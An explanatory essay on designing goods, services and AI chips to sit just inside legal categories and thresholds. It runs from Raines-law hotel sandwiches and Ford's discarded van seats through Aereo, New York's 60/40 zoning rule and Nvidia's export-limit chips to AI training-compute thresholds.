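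Ingraham thought no fixed rule could define a meal. He quoted both the generous 1904 opinion and Hiscock's primary-purpose test, and combined them by asking how things would have looked to a person of ordinary intelligence. The keeper could act on appearances if they suggested that the customer had come for a meal and that the drink went with it. Serving food with the liquor was not enough by itself. A room without cutlery, where people came and went with drinks and nobody seemed to be dining, suggested that the customers had not come for a meal.

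Laughlin, who later wrote the delicatessen opinion, agreed with the majority about the law but not about the evidence. Several witnesses, three of them apparently disinterested, had said that the agents ordered sandwiches first on the June 10 visit. In Laughlin's view, a keeper may fairly assume that a customer who asks for food and then a drink is hungry, even if the food goes uneaten, because people sometimes order a meal and then find they don't want it. He also pointed out that the staff had recognised the agents before taking their orders, which made it unlikely that the staff would have broken the law in front of them. He thought no licence would be safe if a hotel couldn't protect its own with corroborated testimony from its employees.

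Ingraham's approach is a fairer test than it may sound, because it depends on something a keeper can see, such as whether his dining room has forks, rather than on what a customer is thinking.

Laughlin's objection is stronger when the only dispute is over who said what first. The hotel's witnesses said the food was ordered before the drink, which was exactly the sequence that the 1904 opinion had made safe. They may have been telling the truth, but coached witnesses would have given the same account.

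### Agents who said they wouldn't eat

The hotels' routine had changed little by May 1912, when staff at one hotel made agents who asked for whisky sign the register, go to a room upstairs and accept sandwiches. These steps satisfied both definitions of a guest. Kellogg, in *In re Farley*, called the register and the sandwiches "mere devices" and revoked the licence.

*Farley v. Bronx Bath & Hotel Co* (McLaughlin, 1914) describes two agents' visit to a grill room on a Sunday afternoon in December 1912. The tables had cloths but no cutlery, napkins or salt. The agents asked for whisky, and the waiter said they would have to order something to eat. He offered ham or cheese sandwiches at ten cents and chicken at twenty. One agent told him to bring anything, since they weren't going to eat it. Two ham sandwiches arrived with a pot of mustard, followed by the whisky, and the agents then bought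 a second round.

The trial judge had dismissed the case and inferred that the state's agents were conspiring to bring about a violation. McLaughlin disagreed, reasoning that the sandwiches didn't protect the hotel because it knew its customers didn't want a meal, and that agents who bought a drink to find out whether a hotel was breaking the law were doing their job. The court ordered a new trial, with one judge dissenting.

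In the 1904 opinion, the court accepted a sandwich as a sufficient meal, but many hotelkeepers who relied on sandwiches lost. VinePair's statement that the courts accepted them is therefore too broad. The reported cases probably make the law look more effective than it was, because the agents often announced that they had no interest in food, which an ordinary drinker had no reason to do. A regular who asked for a sandwich and then a whisky, without saying he wasn't hungry, gave the hotel a good defence.

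### A sixpenny meat pie

In 1911, a court in the Transvaal, in South Africa, accepted a sixpenny meat pie as a meal under a rule that let a hotel sell liquor on Sundays to people taking meals. The court held that the customer's intention was immaterial, apart from any outward sign of it, and that it made no difference whether the drink accompanied the food or the food accompanied the drink. The food had to be sufficient for a meal, and the court would reject it only if there was so little that it was plainly an excuse for a drink.

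This is easier for the hotelkeeper, who only has to look at the plate, and it protects the diner who came for the wine. But drinkers also learn from it that they can get a Sunday drink by buying a pie. Four corned beef sandwiches for four men might well have satisfied the rule too.

English courts applying licensing laws that tied some drinking to meals were also generous about what counted as a meal. In *Solomon v Green* (1955), sandwiches and sausages on sticks qualified. In *Timmis v Millman* (1965), two men were drinking in a hotel bar after normal hours, and the court found that their sandwiches, together with beetroot and pickles, were substantial enough to be a table meal.

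In *Marshall v. O'Connell* (1955), a New York court upheld the liquor authority's refusal to renew the licence of a restaurant whose food sales were about 5% of its alcohol sales. No rule set a minimum ratio, but the court held that food sales this negligible justified the refusal because the business was no longer a genuine restaurant. Sales records are harder to fake than a single order. A bar can serve a sandwich whenever an inspector appears, but to improve its ratio it has to sell a lot of food or falsify its books.

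### The bedrooms

Ten bedrooms cost far more to supply than a sandwich, but the requirement didn't keep most saloons out, partly because saloonkeepers recovered some of the expense by letting the rooms to prostitutes and unmarried couples. A history of New York politics that Ray Burdick Smith published in 1922 includes the complaint that the law, a measure against Sunday drinking, had "offered a premium on the transformation of saloons into hotels with bedrooms".

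Some of the rooms didn't meet the legal requirements, or may not have been available. O'Connor's building had too few bedrooms, some of them too small, with partitions that were too thin. He had obtained his licence by stating that the building complied. He argued in his defence that an excise agent had looked at the place and told him it was all right. Hiscock rejected this because O'Connor could see the defects as well as anyone, and an agent's assurance couldn't excuse him from the statute.

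In January 1905 members of the New York Anti-Saloon League founded the Committee of Fourteen to get rid of the Raines law hotels. The committee demanded inspections to separate real hotels from saloons, and a law of May 1905 required the city to inspect the premises before a licence was issued. According to Akarinohon's *Committee of Fourteen*, most of the hotels had closed by 1911. The inspections probably contributed, because they replaced an applicant's word with a physical check of the premises. But the committee was also campaigning against the hotels throughout this period, and the courts were revoking licences, so it isn't clear from the closures how much the inspections achieved alone.

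Inspecting bedrooms did not stop hotels from serving sandwiches so that they could sell liquor. The hotel on Seventh Avenue sold the four whiskies a year after the inspection law, in a building that the state agreed was a lawful hotel. The agents in the Bronx were served ham sandwiches six years after that.

### Chicken wings and Scotch eggs

The meal condition returned during the COVID-19 pandemic. In July 2020 New York required bars to serve food with alcohol, hoping to keep customers seated instead of crowding together. Some bars responded with "Cuomo chips", a token snack named after Governor Andrew Cuomo. Taxgirl's *Cuomo's Comments on Rules Requiring Bars to Serve Food Have Some Crying* (2020) reports that the State Liquor Authority then clarified that food had to be similar "in quality and substance" to sandwiches and soups. Garretson had dismissed the sandwich as a subterfuge, but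 it was now a standard for other food. Salads, wings and hot dogs qualified, while a bag of chips, a bowl of nuts or candy alone did not.

Like the Transvaal court, the authority considered the food and not the customer's motives. That approach suited a pandemic rule better than it would have suited the Raines law, because someone who orders wings only to get a beer may still sit at a table while he drinks it, which serves at least part of the rule's purpose. A Sunday drinker with an untouched sandwich, by contrast, was doing what the 1896 ban was supposed to prevent.

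In late 2020, England also allowed some pubs to serve alcohol only with a substantial meal, and officials had trouble saying what counted as one. The cabinet minister Michael Gove called a couple of Scotch eggs a starter, then accepted that a Scotch egg was a substantial meal. Morton writes that Greater Manchester Police had difficulty deciding whether a slice of pizza qualified.

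## Goods and services built to fit a legal category

The saloonkeepers added bedrooms to buildings they already had, but a manufacturer can design a product from the start around the features that a legal category names. This has a long history in customs law, because a tariff schedule sorts imports into named categories, called headings, each with its own rate of duty. Designing goods to qualify for a lower rate is known as tariff engineering. Makers of AI chips have similarly designed processors to fall just below American export limits.

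The United States charges importers a 2.5% duty on a vehicle "principally designed for the transport of persons" and 25% on a van or truck for goods. The gap dates from the 1960s, when Europe raised its duty on American chicken and the United States retaliated with the 25% duty on trucks, which people in the trade still call the chicken tax.

### A seat made to be thrown away

In 2009 Ford began importing a small van, the Transit Connect, from a factory in Turkey. It sold the van in two versions, a passenger wagon and a two-seat cargo van. Ford built each vehicle to order, so it knew which ones would carry goods, and it marked them with a 6 or 7 as the sixth character of the identification number. But every cargo van arrived with a second row of seats, and Ford declared it as a passenger vehicle. For a hypothetical van worth $15,000, this would cut the duty from $3,750 to $375.

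The history of the seat comes from the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Ford Motor Co. v. United States* (2017). The first cargo vans had a rear seat identical to part of the wagon's back row and built to last about 150,000 miles. Ford considered sending the removed seats back to Turkey for reuse, but Turkish customs law prevented that, so it looked for a seat that would cost less to throw away.

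Partway through the 2010 model year, Ford dropped the head restraints, a pad in the backrest and the parts that secured the seat when folded. Late in 2010 it removed four of the seven wires in the backrest and a noise-reducing rubber pad, and switched to a cheaper grey cover that didn't match the front seats. It also stopped painting the exposed metal. An engineer at the Turkish plant wrote that the seats "will be scrapped in US, will not be used anytime". The seats still had to meet crash standards, so Ford kept the seat belts and the anchors for a child seat.

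After the vans cleared customs but before they left the port, a contractor removed the second-row seats and their belts. It then fixed a steel panel over the footwell, laid a cargo mat and, on some vans, replaced the side windows with solid panels. The seats were recycled or discarded. Ford had signed the contract for this work before anyone ordered the vans in the case. According to Customs, removing a seat took less than a minute.

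The chance of rejection was low at first. Between March 2010 and November 2012, Customs finalised 477 entries of Transit Connects at the passenger rate, 446 of them without review. Officers in Baltimore became suspicious in the winter of 2011–12, while reviewing entries to train a colleague. In January 2013 the agency ruled that the vans were subject to a 25% duty, and Ford sued over one shipment. Ford's *Reply Brief for Petitioner* (2020) maintains that senior customs officials had known about the conversions from the beginning.

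### The van as it arrived

Judge Mark Barnett of the trade court ruled for Ford. Tax courts have doctrines that put substance over form, but customs law starts with the article as it arrives at the border. In *Worthington v. Robbins* (1891), the Supreme Court held that enamel intended for watch dials didn't count as "watch materials", because nothing about the enamel showed how the importer would use it. Barnett concluded that Ford's plan to remove the seats and its wish to pay less duty were irrelevant.

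To classify the Transit Connect, Barnett used a test from a 1994 case about the Nissan Pathfinder. Under that test, a court weighs structural features, such as the chassis and suspension, and auxiliary ones, such as seats and footwells, to decide whether the maker designed the vehicle more for people than for goods. The Transit Connect shared its chassis and drivetrain with the Ford Focus, a passenger car. It had windows in its sliding doors, child locks, coat hooks and carpeted footwells. The rear seat, Barnett wrote, was "still a seat, albeit a cheaper and, perhaps, less attractive one". He noted that some of the missing parts were meant to keep the folded seat out of the way of cargo, so removing them took nothing away from passengers.

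### What "designed" lets a court ask

Three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit unanimously reversed that decision in *Ford Motor Company v. United States* (2019), relying on the words "principally designed for". One dictionary meaning of "designed" is "intended" or "planned", so in their view a court applying the heading may properly ask what the maker chiefly intended the vehicle to do.

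The structural features still favoured Ford, but the cargo area had a bare metal floor, there were no vents or speakers in the back, and the seat had no headrests. The evidence about use was worse for the company, and the judges described the rear seats as a "sham". Ford's brochures offered the van with two seats, its market research had found that the van had little appeal as a personal vehicle, and it had never tested the cheap seat with consumers.

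The government argued that the van's seats were a "disguise or artifice", which would have allowed Customs to ignore them. In a footnote, the court declined to decide this, because the van didn't qualify for the tariff heading even with the seats counted. The opinion therefore doesn't establish that a temporary feature is always an artifice.

The judges said they had kept to the rule that goods are classified by their condition on arrival, because they were looking at plans Ford had made before importation. That is only partly convincing, because they also relied on what happened to the vans afterwards and how buyers used them. They probably didn't need that evidence, since a contract signed in advance to discard every seat was already strong evidence about the design.

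The same court refused to rehear the case in October 2019, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Case Updates* (2019), and SCOTUSblog's *Ford Motor Company v. United States* records that the Supreme Court declined on June 29, 2020, to hear it. Ford later agreed to pay $365 million (U.S. Department of Justice, *Ford Motor Company Agrees to Pay $365M to Settle Customs Civil Penalty*), in a settlement that Violation Tracker dates to March 11, 2024. The settlement covers hundreds of thousands of vans and also resolves claims that Ford understated the value of some of them, so the payment isn't only for the dispute over the seats. It includes no finding of liability, and Ford admitted none and disputed much of the government's account, according to Reuters' *Ford to pay $365m in US import tariff evasion case* (2024).

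### Sugar, pearls and molasses

Both sides in the Ford case relied on much older disputes. In the 1870s American duties on sugar depended on its colour, a rough guide to how refined it was, with lower rates for darker sugar. Some producers darkened their sugar with molasses during manufacture. In *Merritt v. Welsh* (1881), the U.S. Supreme Court held that actual colour was the only test, at least for sugar not coloured after manufacture. The Court saw no fraud where the importer described the goods truthfully and let officers examine them. Ten years later, in *Seeberger v. Farwell*, it allowed a manufacturer to put 6% cotton into woollen goods to get a lower rate.

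*United States v. Citroen* (1912) concerned the import duty on 37 pearls. The rate was 60% for strung pearls and 10% for loose ones. The eventual owner had worn the pearls as a necklace before they were imported and had them strung again afterwards, but they crossed the border loose. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the lower rate. It added that nobody can escape a duty by "disguise or artifice", and cited an importer who had hidden good tobacco in bales of poor tobacco.

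The justices also said that Congress's reasons for taxing strung pearls more heavily were not their concern. This makes substitutes hard to identify in tariff cases. A duty may be meant to raise revenue, protect a domestic industry or, in the case of vans, retaliate for a tax on chicken, but judges mostly ask whether the article is what the tariff heading names.

In the 1990s, Heartland By-Products used molasses to avoid a US import quota on sugar syrup. The quota covered syrup in which non-sugars made up no more than 6% of the dissolved solids. Heartland imported syrup with enough added molasses to exceed that limit, then removed the molasses. Customs approved the arrangement but revoked its approval after American sugar producers petitioned against it. The trade court sided with Heartland in 1999, and the Federal Circuit reversed in 2001. The majority deferred to Customs' view that the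 molasses was a "foreign substance" and so didn't count towards the 6%. Only Judge Friedman, in a separate opinion, called the scheme an artifice, writing that adding and removing the molasses had no manufacturing or commercial purpose.

The two main accounts differ on where acceptable design ends. For Barnett and Ford, artifice means concealment, as with the tobacco. For Friedman and Customs, it also includes making something that won't be sold or used in that form after it crosses the border. Customs once classified a pair of overalls as shorts because the buyer was going to remove the bib and throw it away. Each account has difficulty explaining some of the cases.

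| Case | What the importer brought in | Hidden from officers? | Did that condition last? | Lower burden allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Merritt* | Sugar darkened in manufacture | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Seeberger* | Woollens with a little cotton | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Falk v. Robertson* (1890) | Good tobacco inside poor tobacco | Yes | Not relevant | No |
| *Citroen* | A necklace's pearls, unstrung | No | No | Yes |
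| *Heartland* | Syrup with removable molasses | No | No | No |
| *Ford* | Cargo vans with rear seats | Disputed | No | No |

Concealment explains the tobacco case but not the syrup case, because Customs was fully aware of the syrup. Permanence explains the syrup and van cases but not the pearl case. Friedman's test does better, since jewellers trade in loose pearls and Heartland's syrup had no market with the molasses in it, but its result depends on how one describes the product. Ford said there was a real market for passenger vans, while the government replied that no customer could order this van with a back seat.

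A simpler explanation is that the headings are worded differently. Colour and stringing are physical states, so an importer who changes them changes what the law taxes. "Principally designed" refers partly to a plan, which adding a removable seat does not change. On this reading, a design is accepted if it changes the product in the respect that the heading names, rather than only changing how it looks to an inspector.

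Even that line can produce strange results. In 1892 the Supreme Court allowed the lower duty on gunstocks whose importer had arranged for someone else to import the barrels. Five years later an appeals court treated stocks and barrels that arrived on the same ship for the same importer as complete guns.

### The case for a predictable tariff

Business groups supported Ford because they were worried about other companies' imports. *Brief of the National Association of Manufacturers and the Chamber of Commerce*, filed in March 2020, argues that a factory using hundreds or thousands of imported parts can't plan an investment without knowing the duty on them. Officers at 328 ports make these decisions every day, and officers who agree on what an object is may still disagree about what its importer intends. The problem would also affect goods other than vans, because the tariff schedule uses the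 word "designed" for portable lamps, furniture for sewing machines and many other products.

The groups' best example is a 2009 ruling on the Dodge Sprinter. The vans arrived as cargo vehicles, and the importer planned to convert them into passenger vehicles. Customs charged the higher rate because of their condition on arrival. It also charged Ford the higher rate, although Ford should have paid 2.5% under that test. If intended use decides instead, Dodge had at least an argument for 2.5%, though a bare cargo van would lack many of the physical features that courts also weigh.

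In its *Response to Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice answered that courts had considered use under this heading for decades, and that Ford could have asked for a ruling before it shipped any vans. Heartland did get a favourable ruling, but lost it. The older test wasn't quick either, as the Pathfinder case took a three-week trial with test drives and testimony from Nissan's engineers.

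The argument from predictability is strong for an importer who honestly can't tell which heading applies to a part, but weaker for Ford, which knew which vans would lose their seats and was, at most, unsure about the law. A rule that treated any van with a crash-worthy back seat as a passenger vehicle would be clear, but every manufacturer would then know it could qualify by installing such a seat and later discarding it.

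### One antenna per viewer

A company can also design a service to fit a legal definition. American copyright law lets the owner of a television programme control public performances of it, including transmissions to the public, but not private ones. Someone who watches a broadcast using a home antenna owes the owner nothing. Aereo, a New York company that launched in 2012, designed its service so that every transmission would count as private.

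The design followed *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings*, a 2008 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York. The cable company Cablevision let customers record programmes on its central hard drives instead of on a box at home, and it kept a separate copy for each customer who recorded a programme. The court held that playing back a copy was not a public performance because only that customer could receive the transmission.

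Aereo applied this to programmes that were still on the air. It filled a warehouse with thousands of dime-sized antennas. When a subscriber picked a show, the system tuned one antenna for her alone, saved a copy in her own folder and began streaming from that copy a few seconds later. If a thousand people watched the same match, Aereo used a thousand antennas and made a thousand copies, although one good antenna could have served them all. In 2013 the Second Circuit followed its earlier ruling and refused to halt the service. Judge Denny Chin dissented, calling the system a "Rube Goldberg-like contrivance".

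The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three in *American Broadcasting Cos. v. Aereo* (2014). Justice Breyer's majority opinion began with the early cable companies, which picked up broadcasts with a large antenna and sent them by wire to people's homes. The Court had held in 1968 and 1974 that these companies did not "perform" the programmes, and Congress rewrote the law in 1976 to cover them. Breyer thought Aereo was doing almost the same thing. A cable system sent out its channels constantly, whereas Aereo's equipment sat idle until a subscriber clicked, but he didn't think the difference mattered to the viewer or the broadcaster. The separate copies didn't help Aereo either, since a company can transmit one performance to the public through many individual streams. He left remote storage and cloud services for later cases, and the decision did not overrule *Cartoon Network*.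 Cablevision's position was also different, because it held licences for the channels it carried and Aereo held none.

Justice Scalia, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, would have decided the case by asking who chose the programme. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card, because the customers decide what to do with the machinery it supplies. He accused the majority of finding "guilt by resemblance" and expected years of litigation over which services were enough like cable. He agreed that Aereo's conduct ought not to be allowed, but the broadcasters still had other claims to pursue, and he thought Congress should close any loophole in the law.

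In some ways Aereo had a better case than Ford. Its antennas worked and stayed in use, nobody hid them, and an appeals court had already approved the one-copy design. It lost because the majority compared the whole service with the businesses Congress had legislated about, instead of examining each transmission. Scalia objected that this method makes it hard for a company to tell in advance how much resemblance is too much, which is close to the importers' complaint.

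Aereo then used the comparison to argue that it qualified for the licence that the law grants cable systems to carry broadcasts for a set fee. A federal judge in New York rejected the argument in October 2014, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy the next month.

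## Staying on the permitted side of a number

A company that must guess how closely it resembles a cable system might prefer a numerical threshold. New York City set one for adult bookshops and strip clubs in 1998. In 1995 the city had barred "adult establishments" from residential districts and most commercial and manufacturing ones. Elsewhere they had to stay at least 500 feet from schools, day-care centres, houses of worship and one another. This left them about 11% of the city's land. The limits applied to any business with a "substantial portion" of adult stock or floor space, and some owners argued in federal court that the phrase was unconstitutionally vague.

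The city's buildings department responded by setting the portion at 40% of the stock or floor space open to customers. *689 Eatery Corp. v. City of New York* (Liman, 2024) recounts that the city's lawyer told the court that a business complied if it devoted less than 40% of its floor space to adult use, and the owners withdrew the argument. City planners had suggested the same figure in 1995, but only as a general guideline, with an exception for shops that packed a large adult stock into a small area.

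### Kung-fu films by the carton

A shop can lower the percentage of its stock that is adult without removing any adult videos. One with 3,000 adult videos could get under 40% by adding just over 4,500 other videos. According to the planning department, many shops bought cartons of old instructional videos, kung-fu films and cartoons, which were cheap in bulk, and often stocked dozens of copies of the same title. Inspectors frequently found these videos gathering dust.

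The clubs had to spend more. One paid $20,000 to confine its dancers to less than 40% of the space and turn the rest into a sports bar, plus $5,000 for more subdued signs. Another put up opaque partitions and televisions for about $10,000.

The spending made sense because crossing the line triggered the whole burden at once. A shop with 41% adult stock had to move or close, and one with 39% did not. Suppose getting below a line saves a business 100 and each percentage point of reduction costs it 5. Any business less than 20 points over the line gains by getting just below it, and none gains by going further. Japanese carmakers clustered their vehicles at the weight steps for the same reason.

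The kung-fu films lowered the adult share of the stock, which was the measured quantity. A business can also shift the activity that the rule is meant to limit into a form that nobody measures. A bookshop could rely on private booths for watching adult films, for example, because booths take up little floor space and add nothing to the stock.

By 2000 the city counted 136 adult businesses, and 101 of them used the 60/40 rule to stay in places where planners hadn't meant to allow them. Those 101 were a third fewer than the 148 in prohibited places in 1995, so the zoning had some effect. But 26 new ones opened in such places between 1998 and 2001.

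The city called this sham compliance and took shops to court. One of them was Les Hommes, a Manhattan video shop whose stock was only 24% adult. The trial judge ruled against it because the other videos were for sale but not for rent, and the selection had barely changed in months. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, reversed that ruling in December 1999, in an opinion reproduced in FindLaw's *City of New York v. Les Hommes*. The judges held that the stock was either accessible to customers or it wasn't, and that the owner's good faith was irrelevant. Customers had bought 52 of the non-adult videos over several months. The Raines law had made good faith part of its definition of a hotel guest, but the city's guidance on the 40% figure contained no similar requirement. New York courts also read zoning limits in the owner's favour.

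### Had the businesses changed?

In 2001 the city rewrote the rule. A club now counts as adult if it regularly features topless dancing in any part of the premises. Bookshops keep the 60/40 test, but a shop's non-adult stock doesn't count if the shop has any of eight features, such as viewing booths.

Owners sued, arguing that the changes violated their right to free speech. In 2005 the Court of Appeals reduced the case to the factual question of whether the 60/40 businesses still resembled those the city had linked to crime and falling property values. The city presented evidence on about 14 bookshops and 10 clubs. All but one of the bookshops had booths, with an average of about 17, and many sold sex toys in the supposedly non-adult section. The clubs offered topless dancing for 16 to 18 hours a day.

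Some businesses had changed more than this suggests. Pussycat Lounge had opened a concert venue that often drew more people than its topless club, and in one Brooklyn bookshop the non-adult section had more customers than the adult one. In 2012 a trial judge found that sexual material no longer dominated these businesses. An appeals court agreed in 2015, judging that three of the four factors on its checklist, including the size of the signs, didn't support the city.

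Fahey (2017), in *For the People Theatres of N.Y., Inc. v City of New York*, reversed that decision for the Court of Appeals. He objected that the checklist gave signs the same weight as the promotion of sexual material, which he considered the real issue. He reasoned that a shop that advertises its booths keeps its sexual focus even if it has copies of *Time* at the front. The checklist was also easy to satisfy, since an owner could take down a large sign as easily as buy a box of cartoons.

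The ruling doesn't establish that every 60/40 business was a sham. Fahey required only modest evidence from the city, which didn't have to study a representative sample. He was also deciding whether the city could tighten its rule, not whether anyone had broken the old one, a question on which *Les Hommes* had already favoured the shops.

The federal courts later reached the same result. One judge suspended enforcement in 2019, but Judge Liman upheld the amendments in February 2024 after a trial on written evidence. The Second Circuit affirmed his ruling in *59 Murray Enters. v. City of New York* (2025), an order that sets no precedent. The court noted that the 32 affected businesses could choose from more than a thousand lots if they moved. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the owners' petition on January 12 (*Order List*, 2026).

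### Chips built below two limits

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to export advanced AI chips to China, to slow China's development of military AI and supercomputers. The rule covered only chips with both a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and an interconnect speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand, and interconnect speed is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with other chips.

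Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scored 4,992 (312 × 16), and its interconnect ran at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month of the rule, Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing performance but an interconnect speed of 400. Nvidia said publicly that the A800 met the government's test. It later made a Chinese version of the faster H100, the H800, and reduced the interconnect speed from 900 to 400.

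A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia had to lower only one number. It chose interconnect speed, the reduction that hurt its customers less. A slower interconnect is still a real handicap because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, which is why regulators had picked that measure. But engineers can partly work around it by scheduling calculations to run while data are in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

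### The H20, measured

In October 2023 BIS dropped the interconnect test, which brought the A800 and H800 under export controls. It kept the processing score, now called total processing performance (TPP), and added a limit on performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density limit, a buyer could have matched one large chip by combining several small ones that each fell below the TPP limit.

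The new rule required a licence for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if the density was at least 5.92. Exporters had to report chips in a band below these limits to the government before shipping them. The band began at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2.

Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20, a cut-down H100. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second and has an area of about 814 square millimetres.

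- TPP = 148 × 16 = 2,368
- Performance density = 2,368 / 814 = 2.9

The H20's total processing performance (TPP) was just under 2,400, and its performance density was too low to trigger the restriction that applies from a TPP of 1,600. Nvidia lowered the TPP by disabling much of the H100's circuitry, and because the chip stayed the same size, its density fell too. Two smaller chips that Nvidia prepared at the same time were close to other limits.

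| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Limit it narrowly avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | TPP of 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.1 | Density of 3.2 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | TPP of 1,600 |

It is unlikely to be a coincidence that three chips each stop within 4% of a different limit. Nvidia also made a slower version of its RTX 4090 gaming card, with a TPP of about 4,700. The density limits didn't apply to that card because they covered only chips designed or marketed for data centres.

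The H20 had about 85% less processing performance than the H100, which made it much worse for training. But the 2023 rule measured neither memory speed nor interconnect speed, so the H20's memory was faster than the H100's, at 4 terabytes per second against 3.35, and its interconnect was back at 900 gigabytes per second. Memory speed matters most when a trained model is answering questions, since the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each piece of text it produces. The H20, which was legal to export, could therefore outperform the restricted H100 at this work. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes and serves one user at a time, an H20 can read it about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times.

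In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, along with other chips that matched its memory or interconnect speed. Nvidia then prepared another chip for China, the RTX 6000D. Reuters reported that its memory ran at 1,398 gigabytes per second, just below the 1,400 at which the new restrictions started.

Policy has not moved steadily towards tighter limits. The government agreed to license the H20 again in the summer of 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) describes a January 2026 rule that ended the presumption against exporting chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Officials now consider applications case by case if the exporter meets conditions that include independent testing in the United States. The rule applies to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below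 6,500 gigabytes per second. Officials therefore now measure memory speed, which they did not when Nvidia designed the H20, but they also consider applications for the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP.

### Renting instead of buying

A Chinese company could also use advanced chips without moving them, by renting time on them in a data centre that someone else owned in, say, Malaysia. By 2026 a firm headquartered in China needed a licence to acquire such chips wherever its offices were, as guidance from BIS (2026) confirmed in May. But the export rules covered what crossed a border, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was outside them because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

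BIS (2026) said that a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, was meant to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million in combined TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, each with a TPP of about 15,800.

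The obligation can also fall on the data centre. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), an operator that already supplies more than the limit has 90 days to get a licence. The rule also covers using the chips to train models for the restricted companies, according to the article, so they can't avoid it by having an intermediary train a model and hand it over.

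Customers may try to stay below this number too. A cluster of 750 H100s running at 40% of its rated speed would need a little over four months to match the computation used to train DeepSeek-V3. Training the most advanced models takes far more computation, so the limit still constrains a company trying to match them.

The drafters anticipated some obvious workarounds. The rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads, so splitting one training run between two connected buildings doesn't help. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS can also require a licence by telling a supplier that particular items are too likely to end up in a data centre that provides access above the limit. Renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might still work for separate jobs, though this is a prediction,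 since the rule is only weeks old. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, which gives customers a reason to describe their work as a recommender system.

The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation, and then issued the rule without it.

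### Counting operations in a training run

Legislators have used a similar measure to decide which AI developers face the strictest rules. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Its developer must test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and imposes its heaviest duties only on those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

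A common estimate of training computation is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of tokens (the short pieces of text it learns from). DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives an estimate of about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a third of the European threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model was competitive with leading American ones.

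A developer whose planned run would take 1.05 × 10^25 operations could train on 10% fewer tokens and finish below the threshold with a slightly weaker model. Developers can also make a model more capable without adding much to the count. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The AI Act's preamble counts the computation used to generate those outputs towards the small model's total, but doesn't mention the much larger amount used to train the large model. Developers can also let a model do more computation when it is in use. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, many models have reached better answers by using more computation on each question, and none of that computation counts as training.

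Thresholds on training computation also become less effective as training methods improve, even when nobody is trying to avoid them. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Epoch AI and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, a capability that once took 10^25 operations would take about 1.25 × 10^24 two years later. A developer who benefits from this, like the parent in the carpool lane with a six-year-old, didn't arrange anything to satisfy the rule.

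Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies another's model becomes responsible as the provider of a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the company could use almost 2 × 10^25 to modify it and stay under the limit, although training a new model with half that amount would trigger the presumption of systemic risk. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the Commission sets the limit for modifying a model in the systemic-risk class at a third of the 10^25 threshold. Fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of either limit.

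### Is anyone stopping short?

Nvidia's chips are documented cases of threshold design, because anyone can multiply their published specifications and see how close the results are to the limits. The evidence about training runs is much weaker. Yew and colleagues cite work that describes compute thresholds as open to gaming, but they found little documentation of avoision under the AI Act by 2025. They often rely on precedents from other fields.

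Leading developers have not treated 10^25 as a ceiling. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. A better model is probably worth far more to these companies than the extra duties cost. The incentive to stop short should be strongest for a smaller company whose planned run would end slightly over the threshold. The method that revealed added weight in Japanese cars would be hard to use here, because few developers come near the threshold and many don't publish their figures.

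In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argues that a fixed compute threshold is a poor guide to which models are dangerous, because the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Her argument doesn't depend on showing that developers deliberately avoid the threshold.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they defend compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model's capabilities. Compute is also fairly cheap to measure, and a threshold spares the many developers whose models are too small to raise the concern. Heim and Koessler would use compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what their developers must do.

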